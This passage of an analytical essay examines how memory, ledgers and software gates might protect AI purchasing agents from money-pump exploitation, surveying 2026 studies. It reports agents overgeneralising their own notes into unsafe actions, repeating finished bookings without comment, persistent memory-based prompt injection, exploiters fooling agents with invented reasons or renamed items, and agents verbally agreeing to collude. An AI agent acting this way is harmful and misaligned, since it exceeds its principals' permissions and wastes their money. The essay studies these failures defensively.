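A ledger with prices can solve the second problem. The agent could refuse only trades that would leave the firm with the same goods it held on some earlier date, having paid more for its trades since then than it received. It would then accept the bargain and still refuse Wednesday's offer. But this rule would also stop the firm from paying a dollar to get A back after the move, so somebody has to be able to tell the agent that the firm's needs have changed. That message should come from the principal. If the agent accepts a supplier's word, an exploiter only has to invent a reason, as the reporter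 with the forged company documents did at the *Wall Street Journal*.

An agent with a list loses less money, but its preferences are still cyclic. One reply in the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the similar point that memory in general may prevent the loss but doesn't settle whether it makes sense to describe the agent as having a preference ordering.

### Storing preferences and repairing them

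Memory could also be used to remove the cycle itself. BeliefBank, a system that Kassner and colleagues described in 2021, did something similar for factual beliefs. It stored a language model's answers to simple questions, along with rules connecting them. A solver flipped answers that clashed badly with the others, and the system included related beliefs when it asked the model new questions. The answers became more consistent and more accurate.

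In the printer example, the memory would contain preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A. A rule would require that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The solver would then reverse one of the three preferences, probably the one with the lowest model confidence, and later instances would receive the resulting ranking in their prompts. This fixed ranking would protect the agent even without a record of trades.

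Newer systems tend to store the user's preferences, which change, instead of the model's own answers. *HabitusMem* (2026), which describes one such system, criticises memories that overwrite old entries, because they don't show whether the user changed a preference or merely withdrew it. It also objects to storing a claim without its evidence, since a one-off remark then looks as reliable as a habit. A purchasing memory would have both problems. If "the firm uses printer C" simply replaces "the firm uses printer A", Wednesday's instance has no record that the firm ever had A, or of why it gave it up.

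Agents that write their own rules can also make them too broad. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agent wrote a note, and a fresh session received it along with a high-stakes task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in less than 1 percent of sessions without memory, but in 66 to 81 percent of sessions with its own notes, depending on the type of task. Raw transcripts of the same chores also led to unsafe actions, but usually less often. Of 599 notes, 93 percent were broader than what the user had said.

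A purchasing agent could make the same mistake. If the firm approves one swap, the agent might save a note to accept small upgrade fees from this supplier, making it easier for the exploiter to complete the chain.

### Repeating finished work with the record in view

So far, we have assumed that an agent will use a record if it has one. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this assumption in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, using simulated procurement projects of 5 to 18 steps, such as selecting a vendor or placing the main equipment order. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan once. Twice in each project, the user brought up a finished step again, with a new work-order number but no instruction to redo it. The agent was supposed to confirm that the step was done.

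Zhang and colleagues counted a project as a success only if the agent made no mistakes. The agent had to do each requested step once, leave blocked and cancelled steps alone, and repeat a step only when the user explicitly ordered it. A program checked the bookings, so the scores don't depend on a model's judgement.

The agents often repeated finished steps even with the whole conversation in their context. When Zhang and colleagues reran 248 such requests with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, it booked the step again 52 times. In 42 of those replies, it named the step, checked that the prerequisites were complete, and made the booking without mentioning that the step was already finished. The model had treated a new request as a new order, which Zhang and colleagues call the "fresh-order hazard".

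The original instructions lacked a rule that each step should happen only once. Zhang and colleagues then added one and told the agent to confirm finished steps unless the user ordered a redo. The table shows the share of projects that succeeded when the agent had only the transcript. Each project had 15 steps with many dependencies, and "reasoning" means that the model reasoned before each reply.

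| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | 12% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 34% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 28% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 13% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 50% | 100% |

The rule accounts for only part of the improvement in the Qwen rows, because the order of requests also changed. For Qwen3-235B without reasoning, the new order accounted for 6 of the 16 points. The DeepSeek rows use the same order in both columns but cover only 32 projects each. With the earlier order and no rule, DeepSeek succeeded in 69 percent of projects without reasoning and 38 percent with reasoning, so the exact scores are not very stable.

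Still, the best result suggests that a capable model can use a transcript reliably if it is told what to look for. The printer prompts give no such instruction. An instance that reads "a supplier offers printer A in exchange for printer B and $1" might check that the firm has B and a dollar, just as Qwen3-235B checked the prerequisites, without checking whether the firm has owned A before. The comparison isn't exact, because the second version of the experiment prohibited repeating a finished step, while nothing forbids the firm from buying a printer back.

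Zhang and colleagues also deleted the agent's earlier reply about the finished step before repeating the request, which makes the situation more like a fresh conversation. Qwen3-235B then repeated the step 79 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. When the agent acted through software tools instead of writing a booking line, the rate rose only from 9 to 13 percent. So an agent's own record can make a large difference, but the size of the effect depends on how the agent acts.

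### Showing, telling and blocking

Zhang and colleagues compared an accurate checklist of the steps, used in place of a long transcript, with two stronger measures. One was a direct instruction with each request, such as "step 10 is already done, do not redo it". The other added a gate, software that refused any booking that broke the rules. These are the success rates for the same 15-step projects with the rule stated.

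| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| Transcript and checklist | 36% | 59% | 88% |
| Transcript and instructions | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Transcript, instructions and gate | 97% | 98% | 93% |

The checklist made little difference to the models that weren't reasoning. Qwen3-235B did better when it kept its own ledger, with a success rate of 79 percent, even though nobody checked the entries. But in all 20 cases where it repeated a step that the ledger covered, the ledger already listed the step as done.

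For the printers, this suggests that the firm shouldn't rely only on the agent to read a ledger in its prompt carefully. Software could compare each offer with the ledger and tell the agent, "The firm traded this printer away on Monday," or block the purchase until a person approves it.

Such a gate has to recognise what the supplier is offering. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the requests, for example by calling the main equipment order "the major equipment acquisition", the gate's success rate fell from 100 to 78 percent on the projects they compared. The success rate with the transcript alone did not fall. A supplier who sold printer A under another name might also get past a gate.

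### Whether summaries keep the prices

To refuse Wednesday's trade, an agent needs to know exactly which printers the firm had, what it paid, and when. Zhang and colleagues found that the form of the memory matters for details like these. Adding word-for-word copies of related exchanges to Qwen3-235B's transcript raised its success rate from 50 to 71 percent. The rate was 45 percent with added notes from Mem0, a tool that extracts facts from conversations and rewrites them, which is not significantly different from the rate with the transcript alone. When either kind of memory replaced the transcript, almost every project failed.

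*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly. One memory stored passages of conversation word for word, and the other stored facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted. Everything else was the same, including the search method and the answering model. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the model answered 43.9 percent of questions correctly with the word-for-word memory and 28.0 percent with the extracted memory. On a second set, LongMemEval-S, the figures were 67.4 and 45.4 percent.

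The extracting model has to select what to keep before anyone asks a question. In An's example, a programmer says, "Please use type hints everywhere," and a summary might record that the user prefers type hints but lose the word "everywhere". In a test with planted facts like this, a memory based on summaries reproduced the exact answer 14 percent of the time, compared with at least 89 percent for every memory that kept the original wording.

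These tests measured recall of conversations, so they don't show how often summaries lose prices or holdings. A dollar fee for a printer swap seems like an easy detail to drop, especially if each swap looked unimportant. But trades have a regular form that ordinary conversation lacks. An planted facts that matched the categories the extractor targeted, then asked questions that combined two or three of them. The extracted memory passed 81 percent of the time, and the comparable word-for-word memory about 25 percent.

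A ledger with fixed columns for the item given, the item received, the price and the date should be safe, but a free-form summary probably isn't. The firm can also keep the original messages. An found that storing extracted memories and word-for-word passages together did about as well as storing the passages alone. Word-for-word storage cost 65 percent more per question than extracted memory, but only about 5 percent more per correct answer.

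### Remembering without acting

An agent that can recall a fact may still not use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested this in *Know It, Act on It* with 1,000 user preferences and 16 memory systems. For each preference, they asked about it directly in one session and set a task in another where it should have affected the answer. In one of their examples, a user reveals a peanut allergy while asking for help with an email, then later asks for a Thai dish, and the agent suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they remembered.

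Trading agents may have the same problem with prices. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year. Each agent could save up to 20 notes, such as the prices it had paid. The models reordered goods from honest suppliers 8,647 times, but 16 of the 18 didn't clearly get lower prices as the year went on. This doesn't prove that they ignored their notes, because some may never have written down the old price and others may have had little room to bargain.

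### Whose memory it is

Consumer assistants usually keep a separate memory for each user. *PromptPET* (Yang et al., 2026) reports, for example, that ChatGPT builds an evolving profile of each person from their past conversations and stored facts. Separate memories make sense for personal preferences, but they give a purchasing agent little protection if the "user" is whoever sends the message.

Suppose the agent keeps a separate memory for each supplier account, and the exploiter opens three accounts and makes one offer from each. The first account's memory records a swap of A for C, and the second's records a swap of C for B. The third's is empty when the exploiter offers A. Although the agent has memory, it starts each conversation with no record of the earlier trades. The exploiter doesn't need to hide anything from the firm, whose books would show all three trades.

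The record should belong to the principal and be organized by the goods traded. Whenever anyone offers the firm a printer, the software would load the history of the firm's printers, whoever sold them. This also helps when no one is trying to exploit the agent, because three honest suppliers could by chance make the same three offers an exploiter would.

The record has to cover every trade made with the same funds. In the earlier example with three branches, the South branch had never owned printer A, so a record for that branch alone would not have stopped it from buying A. The firm would also need to process one trade at a time, because if all three instances read the record before any of them has traded, none will find anything wrong. The agent should keep the record private, since an exploiter who saw it would know which offer to make next.

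An attacker can tamper with an agent's stored memory. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in one session that affected an agent in a later one.

### What an experiment with and without memory could find

No known published experiment tests a money pump on the same agent with and without memory. The nearest comparisons cover other tasks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), agents based on GPT-4 set prices for a monopolist and wrote down plans and insights to read in later periods. Prices converged in all 12 runs with these notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them between periods. This shows that notes can make an agent's behavior more stable, although the model is old and the task did not include a cycle of trades.

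Memory could plausibly have at least three results for the printers. The agent might see the cycle and stop paying, it might stick to its earlier choices, or it might not use the memory. We can't always distinguish these results by the completion rate alone, so the table includes further checks.

| | Memory exposes the cycle | The agent sticks to earlier choices | Memory goes unused |
|---|---|---|---|
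| Completed chains, compared with fresh conversations | Fewer | More or fewer | About the same |
| Where any extra refusals occur | At the offer of A, or earlier at the offer of B | At the offer of A, if it keeps to the ranking its choices imply | Nowhere in particular |
| Offers of an identical printer for $1 | No change | More accepted, if it has a habit of saying yes | No change |
| The same record, but with another buyer's name on the trades | Same effect | Weaker effect | No effect |

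Sticking to earlier choices could protect an agent from a money pump or expose it to one. An agent that keeps to the ranking its first two trades imply would refuse the third, much as one model became more consistent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all their questions together. But an agent might instead stick to its pattern of accepting trades and accept the third as well.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's earlier answers to opinion questions influence its later ones, even when nothing in the conversation asks the model to agree with itself. The effect depended on the model's size and training. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a simulated trading agent at one bank received messages from another bank that pushed it to collude. Giving the agent an inherited conversation history more than doubled how often it agreed in words, but the experiment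 found no effect on its trades. With only ten runs in each group, it could easily have missed a modest one. Because an agent's words and trades can differ, an experimenter should count completed trades, not promises to trade or refuse.

If the completion rate doesn't change, the experimenter should ask the agent, in a separate conversation, whether the firm has owned A before. The answer would show whether the memory failed to supply this fact or the agent could recall the earlier trade but didn't let it affect the decision.

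The experimenter could then repeat the test with an added instruction not to pay for anything the firm has already traded away. If the agent refuses to buy A back this time, it could use the record before but had no reason to think it should. On Gustafsson's view that past options are irrelevant, the agent followed its preferences correctly when it bought A back, and the fault lay in those preferences.
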